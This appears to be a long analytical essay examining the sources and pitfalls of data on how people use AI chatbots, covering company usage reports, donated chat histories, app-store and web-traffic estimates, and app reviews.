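People may come to use Claude more like ChatGPT as it reaches a wider public. Among its newest users, 44% of conversations are about personal matters, compared with 38% among those who joined a year earlier. Anthropic's interpretation is that early adopters have more technical needs. It also warns that the comparison leaves out people who joined a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

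Claude's high coding share also doesn't mean that more people code with Claude than with ChatGPT. At those 2025 shares, Claude would have needed at least a ninth as many total conversations as ChatGPT to match its number of programming conversations. In Pew's survey, ChatGPT had about seven times as many American users as Claude.

### How coding can shrink in chat while it grows overall

Programmers increasingly work with agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which can read and change the files of a whole project. The figures for chat leave these out. Suppose that an assistant gets 1,000 messages a day, of which 100 are about code. A year later it gets 1,500, of which 60 are about code, and programmers send another 300 requests to the company's new coding agent. Coding's share of chat has fallen from 10% to 4%. But the number of coding requests has risen from 100 to 360, and coding is now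 20% of everything people send to the company. (These numbers are invented.)

Anthropic has evidence of something similar from its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude, where traffic includes Claude Code's. From August to November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks rose from 44% to 46% of API traffic, while their share of chat fell. By February, their API share was 14% above its August level, according to Anthropic.

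The API figures probably exaggerate the growth, though. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each as a separate task. If one programmer's request becomes 20 calls, it counts 20 times, while a question in chat counts once. The increase shows that more of Claude's API traffic is about code, but not how many more people code with Claude or how much more they get done.

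OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gives a similar explanation for ChatGPT, suggesting that Codex is probably moving technical work towards coding agents. That may well be true for 2026, but it can't explain most of the fall in technical help's share of messages. The 2025 paper already had that share down from 12% to about 5% by the middle of 2025, and OpenAI had launched its Codex agent only that May. Programmers may have moved to other companies' tools before then, such as the code editor Cursor, which The Information mentions. But growth in other uses was probably the main cause. Total traffic had grown nearly sixfold in a year, so the number of technical messages had more than doubled even as their share fell.

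To settle the matter, a company would have to count requests, tokens or hours across both its chat product and its agents. The count still wouldn't cover people who switch to a competitor.

### Copilot, Perplexity and OpenRouter

Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot assistant from January to September 2025. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour of the day, while work and technology dominated on desktop computers during office hours. The overall ranking of topics therefore depends on the mix of phones and computers in the data. Two companies' usage figures could differ a lot simply because one has mostly phone users and the other mostly laptop users.

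Perplexity studied how people use the agent in Comet, its web browser. The agent can click and fill in forms for the user. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) used data from hundreds of millions of interactions and put personal use at 55% of requests to the agent, professional use at 30% and education at 16%. These figures describe people who installed a new kind of browser, not everyone who uses Perplexity to look things up.

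The ten most common tasks made up 55% of requests in the Perplexity study, compared with 24% for Claude in November 2025. But Perplexity's list had only 90 tasks, while Anthropic saw more than 3,000 in its data, and the top ten of 90 tasks will nearly always cover a larger share of requests than the top ten of 3,000. Judging whether Perplexity's users want a narrower range of things would require using the same list for both.

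The OpenRouter study by Aubakirova and colleagues has by far the highest coding share. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. The share is high in large part because OpenRouter mainly serves developers who connect their own software to models. Counting tokens rather than requests raises it further. If only one request in ten were for coding, but each used ten times as many tokens as the others, coding would take up 53% of tokens. A coding agent can easily use that many because it may send large parts of a project to the model repeatedly.

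A programming share of 4% on ChatGPT and one of over 50% on OpenRouter can both be right. Neither is a good estimate of programming's share of AI use worldwide, because that would require combining usage from all the products in the same unit, and the companies don't publish the data needed to do this.

### Who and what is missing

OpenAI's Signals covers only ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out education products and company accounts, so OpenAI warns that its figures understate how much of all ChatGPT use is for learning and work.

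| Missing from Signals | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Company accounts | Too little work |
| Education accounts | Too little teaching and study |
| Codex | Too little programming |
| Users with a declared age under 18 | Too little homework, and possibly too little role-play |
| Deleted accounts | Unclear |
| Users who opted out of training | Unclear, possibly too few sensitive or confidential messages |
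| Other companies' assistants | Depends on what people use them for |

Counting company accounts could raise work's share of ChatGPT use considerably. On personal accounts, 32.2% of messages are for work. If there were one company-account message for every ten on personal accounts, and 90% of the company messages were for work, work's share of the total would be 37.5%. With one for every four, it would be almost 44%. The ratios and the 90% are hypothetical. Companies have been buying more accounts, so the gap between work's share on personal accounts and its share across all of ChatGPT has probably widened. Some of the fall in work's share may therefore come from people moving their work to company accounts.

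People who opt out of training are harder to reason about. Lawyers and doctors may opt out to protect clients and patients, which would remove work messages from the logs. Others may opt out because they discuss their marriage or health, which would remove personal messages. People who opt out are probably among the most careful users, so their absence could also make people seem more willing to share private details than they are. In the British survey by Grosse and Ebert, most regular users didn't know they could opt out, which suggests that the group is small, though it may be large for some topics.

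Leaving out children especially matters for schoolwork. About one in ten messages in the 2025 paper involved tutoring, even among users OpenAI took to be adults. There are good privacy reasons not to study children's conversations, but excluding them means that neither the paper nor Signals can show how commonly teenagers use ChatGPT for homework or companionship. Some teenagers will have given a false age, so their messages are counted as adults' messages.

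### Companies reporting on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to measure, when to publish it and what to call it, and they have a financial stake in the results. Axios points out that personal use helps OpenAI's advertising business, while employees who use ChatGPT for work on personal accounts have often persuaded their companies to buy the expensive version. OpenAI sells advertising only on the Free and Go plans, according to Rijo, and use has moved furthest from work on those plans. OpenAI can use evidence that people ask ChatGPT what to buy when it sells advertising, and evidence that they get work done with it when it sells to companies.

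AI companies also have a political interest in what their logs show. In its report introducing Signals, OpenAI (2026) says that if usage suggests AI is assisting workers and not replacing them, policy should focus more on productivity and the quality of work. That view is reasonable, but a company that sells AI would also prefer policymakers to hold it.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) says that AI is moving from something people ask to "something they put to work". Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it. That compares two settings and doesn't show a change over time. According to United Nations University's summary of the 2025 paper, 56% of work messages asked for a task, so the figure outside work would be at most 28%. If both rates had stayed the same since July 2024, the fall in work's share of messages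 would have lowered the overall share of requests for tasks from about 42% to 37%. People may have started delegating more in both settings, but OpenAI's comparison can't show that.

In their defence, few companies in any industry publish as much about what their customers do. OpenAI publishes its classifiers' prompts, and anyone may download and reuse the Signals data. Economists at Harvard and Duke helped write the 2025 paper, and David Deming of Harvard is still a co-author of *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

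The companies also publish results that don't suit them. OpenAI's files show work and programming making up a shrinking share of ChatGPT use. Anthropic reported that the average wage associated with the tasks people bring to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, which is awkward for a company that promotes itself for demanding professional work. Because the Signals data are public, Rijo could write about the fall in work use the same week OpenAI was promoting its data about work.

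These are strong reasons to believe that the published figures were reported honestly. They are weaker evidence against selective publication, because readers can download only the tables a company chose to release. The co-authors also weren't all outsiders, since Aaron Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist as well as a professor at Duke when the paper appeared.

Outside researchers can run OpenAI's prompts on public conversations, compare the labels with human judgements, and see how much the results change with a slightly different prompt. But they can't run the prompts on a random sample of ChatGPT's traffic, so the error rates on that traffic remain unknown. They also can't confirm that OpenAI's sample was random or find out how many messages each exclusion removes. The tables don't link messages to people, so they can't show how concentrated each use is among users.

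OpenAI could answer several of these questions without releasing any conversations. It could publish total message counts alongside the shares, the number of messages that each exclusion removes, and one month of data sampled both by conversation and by message. Comparing the two samples would show how much of the five-point difference between OpenAI's own figures comes from sampling.

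## Conversations donated to researchers

ChatGPT users can download their chat history and give it to a researcher, which can fill some of the gaps in companies' figures. For example, a history can show how one person's habits change, which OpenAI's tables can't.

### How researchers obtain conversations

WildChat contains conversations from a free chat service whose users agreed to let researchers release what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues counted 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users in one release, but about 95% of those users had only one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, the minimum for inclusion in the *Bowling with ChatGPT* study. WildChat therefore covers a very wide range of requests but has long-term records for very few users.

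WildChat's users know before they start that strangers will read their words, so they may leave out anything that could identify them. They don't seem to hold back otherwise. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a version that omits 1.5 million conversations flagged as toxic, about a third of the total. Yan and colleagues reported a much lower figure for WildChat, 6% of messages, so the collection or the filter must have differed between the two counts. A single user can also distort the data. Cheng and colleagues removed more than 800 nearly identical writing requests that one person had sent in a day.

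Another route relies on Article 15 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people on Prolific up to $12 each to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. Half of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Americans generally don't have this right under European law, so they can use this route only as long as OpenAI offers everyone the same export.

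Researchers can also pay people to export their conversations with the export button, without invoking any law. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used chat histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used the same panel to study ChatGPT use in general. Earlier donations had come from Europe and the United States. Some companies also license conversations. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, which advises brands on how they appear in AI answers and holds a private database of such conversations.

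These projects differ in how much researchers get to see. Karnam and colleagues received the full text but not the file with each person's name and phone number. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a script on the participant's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes CANDOR, a system that lets donors choose which platforms, types of data and dates to share. CANDOR records those choices, so researchers can tell whether a month is missing because the donor withheld it or because they wrote nothing.

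Cheng and colleagues kept no conversations. Their tool sent each participant's chat history to Google's Gemini model for labelling, and the participant then downloaded the labels, inspected them and decided whether to share them with the researchers. People are probably more willing to include private conversations on these terms. But if a category turns out to be badly defined, the researchers can't relabel the conversations.

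### Who donates

Most people who are eligible to donate their conversations don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) started from an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible Prolific members (27%) donated their ChatGPT histories. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 139 people qualified and 52 finished. Many of those who didn't donate may simply have found it a nuisance, since OpenAI can take a day or more to prepare the file.

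Suppose that 27% of eligible people donate their conversations, and that 20% of those donors have asked ChatGPT about their marriage. The share of all eligible people who have done so could then be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who refused have, to about 78%, if all of them have. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires some knowledge of the people who refused.

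A few studies have compared people who donated their records with people who declined. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.ai and asked them for their chat logs, which they could redact first. The 237 people who agreed were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who declined. Donated logs from companion apps may therefore make users seem more open than they are. Sehgal and colleagues found less of a difference when they asked their 767 donors for a further set of records. The 425 who agreed and the 342 who didn't had sent ChatGPT the same median number of messages, about 1.2 a day. But all of them had already donated once, so this is weak evidence about people who never donate.

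### 300 people over three years

*Bowling with ChatGPT* uses InVivoGPT, a dataset of about 825,000 turns in 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance (9.4%), role-play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%).

To study how use changed, Karnam and colleagues compared conversations that used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with those that used GPT-4o. Health's share of conversations was a third higher with GPT-4o and role-play's was nearly three times as high, while the shares for programming and job searching fell by half. Mental health's share rose by 19%, but this was only about one percentage point because the topic is small.

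Several other measures also rose, mostly after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with at least one companion turn in a month | about 40% | nearly 70% |
| Companion turns, average participant | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Conversations in which the person followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | about 11% | almost 50% |
| ChatGPT messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad" | 30% | about 60% |
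| Participants who revealed personal data | 60% to 70% | over 90% |

People using ChatGPT more could explain part of the growth in the first row, but not all of it, because companion turns also rose as a share of each person's total.

Karnam and colleagues call the third row "steering", but it includes ordinary exchanges, such as ChatGPT ending a reply by asking about the user's budget and the user giving it. ChatGPT made a suggestion or asked a question of this kind in 43% of turns, and people went along with it a little under half the time. The rise from 11% to almost 50% could have happened without people becoming more compliant, because if ChatGPT makes more suggestions and people accept the same proportion, they will follow more of them. The researchers have better evidence that ChatGPT's behaviour changed than that its users' behaviour did.

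With 300 people, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 5 points on a figure like 70%, and this sample wasn't random. It was 61% male, and only four participants were 65 or older. The topic shares are also less precise than the number of conversations suggests, because a few participants could supply many of the conversations on a topic. As a hypothetical example, three participants with 1,000 role-play conversations each would supply about a third of the roughly 8,800 in that category. Karnam and colleagues say their results indicate trends and aren't precise estimates for the population.

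The trends can also be misleading. People who joined ChatGPT in 2025 probably differ from those who joined in 2023, so the average across each month's active users can change even if nobody's habits do. Everyone who donated was still using ChatGPT in 2025 or later, so people who tried it in 2023 and gave up are missing. Their absence will tend to exaggerate how much use grows as people get used to it.

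Cheng and colleagues dealt with the changing mix of people by comparing each donor only with themselves. In 140,834 messages from their 52 donors, they looked at subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. They separated requests for the assistant to judge, decide or write something personal from requests for help in thinking it through. Among these questions, the odds that a donor asked the assistant to judge, decide or write rose by 40% a year, which would take a share of 50% to about 58% in a year. Such requests didn't rise significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the assistant to write personal messages for them.

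### Three figures for health

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, released in October 2026, is far larger. An opt-in panel of Americans shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, and the published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults. These figures include three quite different values for health.

| Figure | What it counts | What qualifies as health |
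|---|---|---|
| 10.2% | Conversations | Health and medicine is the main subject, out of 28 |
| 22% | Conversations | A classifier reading every conversation for health finds some, including emotional support |
| 49% | People, over the year | At least one conversation has health as its main or a secondary subject |

Someone might ask for help with an email to their boss about time off for surgery. The main subject is probably work, so the conversation wouldn't count toward the 10.2%. A classifier that looks only for health would probably count it toward the 22%. If health is recorded as a secondary subject, the person also counts toward the 49%, even if they never mention health again.

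Emotional support accounts for less than half of the gap between 10.2% and 22%. It makes up 20% of the health conversations in the broader count, or 4.4% of all conversations. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from conversations like the email about surgery. Some may come from false flags, which would add more than 2 points at a rate of 3%.

The 49% is a share of people, so it also depends on how health conversations are spread across the panel, which averages about 52 conversations per adult. If everyone had 52 conversations, each with an independent 10.2% chance of being mainly about health, over 99% of people would have had at least one about health. The share would be 49% if everyone had only about six conversations. Health conversations must therefore be concentrated among some of the panel, or many members must have shared very few conversations. If many shared very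 few, the 49% would understate the share of regular users who ask about health.

The 49% is the figure to compare with surveys. It is fairly close to the 42% of chatbot users who told Pew they use chatbots for medical advice, although "health" is a broader category. The 22% is more useful for estimating how often an assistant needs to handle health information safely. The 10.2% can be used to rank subjects, and health comes first, ahead of work. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that about a third of messages are for work, because a message can be both about health and for work, such as when a nurse checks a dose.

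With so many people, chance would move the 49% by less than half a percentage point. The larger uncertainty is whether people who let researchers see a year of their conversations resemble people who wouldn't. Panel members may also ask some questions elsewhere because they know researchers will see their next conversation, while people who donate old conversations wrote them without expecting researchers to read them.

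Panels can also link conversations to what people say about themselves. Researchers at Rutgers University found that mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers do. In its published data, OpenAI estimates gender from first names, which don't show whether someone has children. Outside researchers can choose such questions without waiting for a company to decide that the answer is worth publishing.

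### Comparing what people say with what they typed

Researchers can use donated histories to check a person's survey answers against their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 donors to rank the ways they used assistants for personal questions, from eight options, before the donors saw any analysis. In four of the options, the assistant interprets a situation, passes judgement, makes a decision or writes a personal message, and in the other four it helps the person do these things, for example by setting out arguments on both sides.

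Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent use, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. People tended to understate how often they let the assistant decide or judge. When one of those uses was among a person's top three in the logs, they ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for uses in which the assistant only helps. Across the group, asking for a decision ranked third in the self-reports but first in the logs, while asking for different perspectives ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs.

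The logs are an imperfect standard because the model that labelled them agreed with each human annotator only about 73% of the time. People may also mean something other than what they type. Someone who writes "should I take the job?" may want an opinion to argue with, but the model would probably label the message as a request for a decision. Still, 92% of participants agreed that the analysis reflected their use. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

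The study can't be used to correct survey percentages. It had only 52 participants, all of whom regularly used assistants for personal matters, and it measured errors in ranking rather than in percentage points. The direction of the errors is more informative, as people seem to remember the uses that fit how they like to think of themselves.

Sehgal and colleagues found an apparently much larger error, though they compared different groups of people. They asked 504 Prolific members whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study on the site, and 11% said yes. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their ChatGPT histories and Prolific records, 68% had done so. About 63% of the surveyed group used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study and nobody else had, the true figure for the surveyed group would be 43%, nearly four times the 11% who said yes.

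Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers also gave 1,996 people a list experiment, which hides individual answers, and it produced an estimate of 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 19%). Each person answered two lists, which helped make the estimate more precise than one from the simpler design described earlier. Forgetting is a more likely explanation, because the donors had completed an average of about 1,700 studies each and used ChatGPT on only 1% of them. Some may also not have counted asking ChatGPT a single question as help.

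The 68% is probably too high as well, because it measures whether someone has *ever* done something, so a single classifier error is enough to count them. Donors sent ChatGPT a message during about 31 studies on average. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of these, a donor with 31 would have a 61% chance of at least one false flag. The actual false-flag rate is uncertain, since the researchers checked only 100 studies, and the model and the human annotator agreed on 88 of them. People probably under-report, but by less than the two headline figures suggest.

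Providers could run much larger comparisons, and Anthropic has already linked survey answers to usage. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) linked answers from a pop-up survey to labels for the same users' conversations. But the survey mainly asked whether ChatGPT felt more like a tool or a companion. Logs can't show whether an answer to that is correct, so this comparison can't measure error as a question about frequency could.

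### What a donated history leaves out

In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 76.5% of donors used another chatbot or AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had none of those conversations. Some of the fall in programming in InVivoGPT may therefore come from people moving to Claude or Cursor. A project that collects exports from several companies could check this, but it would have to ask each donor for more work and more trust.

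The most private conversations are the most likely to be missing. A person can delete a conversation before exporting the rest, or decline to take part because of a single exchange. Researchers can reduce such deletions by collecting histories before donors know what a study will look for. Sehgal and colleagues' donors gave their ChatGPT histories months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, so they had little reason to delete evidence of using AI on studies.

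Even a complete history usually ends before the person acts on the answer. Tannenbaum examined 67 conversations in which people wanted help with a purchase, mostly hotels. In 49 of them, the user sent no further message about the purchase after the assistant replied. None of the users in the 67 conversations reported buying something or giving up. Asking buyers would be a better way to learn whether the advice led to a sale, since these records can't show it.

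Donated histories also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. Details about family and friends were among the most common kinds of personal data in InVivoGPT. A script can remove a sister's name before the upload, but someone who knows the family may still recognise her from a description of her illness.

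## App-store and web-traffic data

App-store and web-traffic data cover hundreds of millions of people but show much less about each one than donated chat histories, which come only from people willing to share them. The data can show that someone opened ChatGPT on a phone and for how long, but not what the person wanted. Firms such as Sensor Tower, Appfigures and Similarweb sell these figures, nearly all of which are estimates, to investors, advertisers and app makers.

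### How the firms make their estimates

Apple and Google know how many times people download each app, but they give the exact number only to the app's developer. Everyone else can see the app's rank in the store. According to PocketGamer.biz, App Annie, an early app-data firm, matched real sales figures to public ranks, fitted a curve and used it to estimate downloads for the whole store.

In a made-up example, the app ranked 10th gets 100,000 downloads a day and the one ranked 100th gets 10,000. The curve downloads = 1,000,000 / rank fits both points and gives 25,000 for the app ranked 40th. Rank is least informative at the very top, because an app already in first place stays there if its downloads double.

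Appfigures now trains its models on real download and revenue data shared by the developers of hundreds of thousands of apps. The models can still miss small apps because, according to Appfigures, an app in some countries and categories needs as many as 100 downloads in a day to get an estimate.

Revenue is harder to estimate. MWM, which also sells estimates, says that providers' revenue estimates for the same app differ by 20% to 50%. Apptopia, a competitor, claims its estimates are within 20% on absolute values and more accurate on trends. Store-based figures also leave out subscriptions that people buy on a company's website.

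Downloads don't show whether people still use an app, so estimates of active users and time spent need a panel of devices. Sensor Tower publishes its own apps, whose users let it collect data from their phones in exchange for using them. It uses this panel to model the wider population. Like members of an opt-in survey panel, people who install these apps may differ from everyone else, including in how they use their phones.

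For websites, Similarweb's *Introducing New & Improved Mobile Web Data* lists four inputs: a panel, data from internet providers, public data and some sites' own analytics.

| Figure | Who has the real count | What outside firms work from |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Apple or Google, and the developer | Store ranks and real figures from some developers |
| Revenue from the store | Apple or Google, and the developer | The same, sometimes with panel data |
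| Active users and time spent | The developer | A panel of devices |
| Website visits | The site's owner | Panels, internet providers and some sites' analytics |

The published numbers can look more exact than they are. Fortune (2026) reported Similarweb estimates that visits to Gemini's website rose 28.38% in December 2025 while ChatGPT's fell 5.59%. Similarweb's *Why does data have decimal places?* explains that the decimals appear because an algorithm generates the figures.

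*No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of an extremist forum, tested Similarweb against 19 million traffic records the researchers collected themselves. Similarweb underestimated traffic but followed its ups and downs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83. Squaring that gives 0.69, so nearly a third of the variation in one series was unrelated to the other. Estimates for a site as large as ChatGPT's are probably more accurate, but a 5% change in one month could still be an error.

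### General assistants in 2026

ChatGPT's mobile app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). The firm projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of the year, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. It also projected that they would spend over $4 billion on in-app purchases in the same six months. Generative AI websites had 67 billion visits in the first quarter.

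China is largely missing from Sensor Tower's app data. According to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, an article about an earlier Sensor Tower report, the firm covered only Apple's and Google's stores, while people in China mostly download apps from domestic ones.

These data are most useful for comparing products, because the same method covers all of them. Sensor Tower puts monthly users at over 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to The American Bazaar. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, puts average time per user at about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Moore (2026) adds web visits and paying subscribers in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking she wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

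| Measure | ChatGPT compared with Gemini | ChatGPT compared with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the mobile app | 2.5 times | 14 times |
| Web visits, August 2026 | about 2 times | 6 times |
| Monthly users, Sensor Tower's report | 1.7 times | 4.5 times |
| Paying US consumers | 3 times | 3 times |
| Minutes per user per month | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |

ChatGPT leads on every row, but its figure ranges from 14 times Claude's to less than double. Most of Claude's users are on the web, which mobile figures leave out, and an unusually large share of its users pay. The row on paying consumers comes from a panel of American payment cards, so it includes subscriptions bought outside the app stores.

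Outside data can also show people moving between companies, which no company's own logs can. Huang reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in the week of March 9 to 15, 2026, after OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. Downloads and uninstalls alone don't show whether the same people did both. A panel that follows individual phones can, though Huang says only that many users "appeared to switch".

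This data can also be used to check the user numbers that companies report. Google's chief executive said in February 2026 that Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users. Sensor Tower later estimated 662 million, which is 12% lower but within the error that such firms acknowledge. OpenAI reported 900 million *weekly* users the same month, which is compatible with Sensor Tower's estimate of 1.1 billion monthly users.

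Sometimes the outside estimate looks wrong. Fortune reported an estimate of 810 million monthly ChatGPT users in late 2025, when the company's own weekly count was already about 800 million. Both could be right only if almost everyone who used ChatGPT in a month used it every week. Outside estimates would expose a company that reported twice its actual number of users, but they can't show which of two similarly popular assistants has more. They are also less independent than they seem if the company supplies some of the data used to train the estimator's model.

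### Companion apps: fewer users, more hours

Appfigures defines companion apps as those where people interact with synthetic characters meant to have a personality, according to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*. By July 2025, people had downloaded these apps 220 million times and spent $221 million on them.

Appfigures' *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* estimated in October 2025 that Character.AI, the best-known companion app, had 57 million downloads but only $11.5 million in revenue after store fees. That is about a quarter of companion-app downloads but well under a tenth of the revenue, so revenue is a poor guide to which companion apps people use. Downloads don't measure current users either. The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* put Character.AI's monthly users at 20 million.

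Companion apps look much larger when measured by time spent. DatingNews reports Sensor Tower's estimate that Americans spent 580 million hours on them in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million in 2026, apparently over the same quarter. The 2026 figure works out to 235 million hours a month. If companion users averaged only 215 minutes a month, as ChatGPT users do, there would have to be about 66 million of them, or nearly a fifth of all Americans. Yet in Sensor Tower's survey, only 12% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a companion app in the past three months, and older people are probably less likely to use one.

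The average companion user therefore almost certainly spends more time than the average ChatGPT user. If companion apps had 15 million American users, a number chosen only for illustration, each would spend an average of nearly 16 hours a month. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* counts about 144 million Americans who use general assistants through mobile apps. At 215 minutes a month each, they would spend about 1.5 billion hours in a quarter. In this example, companion apps would have about a tenth as many users as general assistants but nearly half as many hours of use.

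Companion websites also rank differently by visitors than by total time spent. Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, used Similarweb to study 110 platforms. Romantic and sexual sites had about 29 million visitors a month, averaging 3 visits of 5 minutes each. Sites that mix companionship with other uses, such as Character.AI, had 13 million, averaging 16 visits of 6 minutes each. Multiplying these rough averages gives 15 minutes a month per visitor for romantic and sexual sites and 96 for mixed sites, so the mixed sites had less than half the visitors but almost three times the total time.

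Time spent on general assistants rose 411% in the United States in 2025, compared with 40% for companion apps, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming in 2025*. DatingNews says that global time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but it probably misread Sensor Tower's figure for all generative AI apps. The headline of a story from the Argentine newspaper La Nación, republished as GDA's *Los estadounidenses pasan más del doble de tiempo con asistentes virtuales* (2026), mistakenly attributes the companion-app hours to "virtual assistants".

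App-store data are useful for spotting a new kind of app early. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* reports that 128 of the 337 companion apps earning money in mid-2025 had launched that year.

### An app's category is not its use

In Sensor Tower's survey, only a third of young companion-app users, or about 4% of everyone that age, said they wanted genuine companionship. Many of the others may have wanted stories or games. Counting all time spent on companion apps as companionship would therefore overstate that use.

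A much larger error in the opposite direction is that someone who treats ChatGPT as a partner is counted as a user of a general assistant. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that 36.7% used ChatGPT, 2.6% Character.AI and 1.6% Replika, another companion app. Character.AI users may post in their own forums, so the gap among all people with AI partners could be smaller. But counting companion-app downloads would miss most of this community.

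Qian and colleagues tried to include such use in their estimate that AI companions receive 46 to 91 million visits a month in Britain. By their figures, romantic and sexual sites receive 5.2 million visits, or 44% of visits to dedicated platforms, so dedicated platforms receive about 12 million in all. The other three-quarters or more of the total is their estimate of emotional use of general assistants, which they could only narrow to between 3.4% and 39.8% of those assistants' use. They also compare the total with Instagram's 67.3 million visits, but that figure counts only web visits, and most people use Instagram through its app.

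App-store and web-traffic data can miss the use of assistants built into other products. A person who asks Copilot to rewrite a paragraph inside Word doesn't visit Copilot's website, and one who uses an assistant built into a phone's operating system may never open an app. If people move from ChatGPT's website to an AI feature in their browser, traffic to the site falls even if they ask just as many questions.

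Rankings also depend on which products qualify. In its sixth edition, published earlier in 2026, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) began including older products with important AI features, such as the design tool Canva and the note-taking app Notion. Moore's October edition dropped products designed mainly for sexual content. Moore says this doesn't mean demand for them has fallen, but a reader comparing the two lists could easily think it has.

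### Browsing panels and survey answers

Some academics buy browsing records instead of relying on published estimates. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) used a panel of Americans who were paid to install a tracking app on their main devices. It covered ChatGPT's first six months, to May 2023. Of the 1,386 panel members who used ChatGPT, 1,344 (97%) used it at least twice. That suggests few people tried it once and gave up, though two uses could have been minutes apart.

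*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used home-computer records from the data firm Comscore and counted a household as an adopter if anyone in it had ever used ChatGPT. The researchers chose this measure so that people who switched to a phone app or another assistant wouldn't be counted as having stopped using AI. Like survey data, the records show ChatGPT spreading rapidly, particularly outside the workplace.

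Household usage rates can differ widely from the individual rates in surveys, even when both are correct. If two adults live together and each has an independent 30% chance of using ChatGPT, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Home-computer records also miss people who have used chatbots only on a phone. This is a bigger problem now than it was in 2023, since Sensor Tower estimates that more than half of American chatbot users use only mobile apps.

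Sensor Tower's panel gives a higher adoption rate than surveys do. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* reports that the top ten assistants' American users equaled roughly 60% of the population in 2025. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in early 2026. Adults are about 78% of the population, so Pew's figure equals 38% of all Americans. Even if every child also used a chatbot, the total would only just reach 60%.

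Sensor Tower may have counted some people twice, for example on a phone and on a work computer. It may also have counted people who opened Gemini by accident, or who used an assistant once and would tell Pew that they don't use one. Pew's respondents may forget or not recognise some of their use. Device records are more reliable for how often a panel member opens an app, but a survey with a random sample is the better source for the share of adults who use AI assistants.

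### What app reviews add

App reviews are closer to forum posts than to traffic data, because people choose to write them. For *What 415,000 App Store Reviews Tell Us*, Rawlings (2025) collected about 1.2 million reviews of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika. He works for Sigma Computing, which sells data-analysis software, and he published the results in an interactive workbook. The company gains publicity from the project but has no obvious stake in which use ranks first, though Rawlings says he already doubted the *Harvard Business Review* ranking when he began.

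Rawlings looked for repeated phrases, labelled a first set of reviews by hand to separate uses from general opinions, and grouped the uses into seven categories. He compared these with categories suggested by Claude and Gemini, tested a prompt on a few hundred reviews, and then had ChatGPT label the rest. He doesn't report how often the labels matched human judgement. Of the 1.2 million reviews, about 415,000 were assigned to a category. Rawlings explains the drop by saying that one review could fit several categories, but that doesn't account for it. Many reviews probably just said that the app was good or bad.

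Across all seven apps, entertainment and companionship ranked highest. Without Character.AI and Replika, the order was knowledge, learning, productivity, companionship and entertainment. The ranking therefore depends on which apps are in the sample and how many reviews each has.

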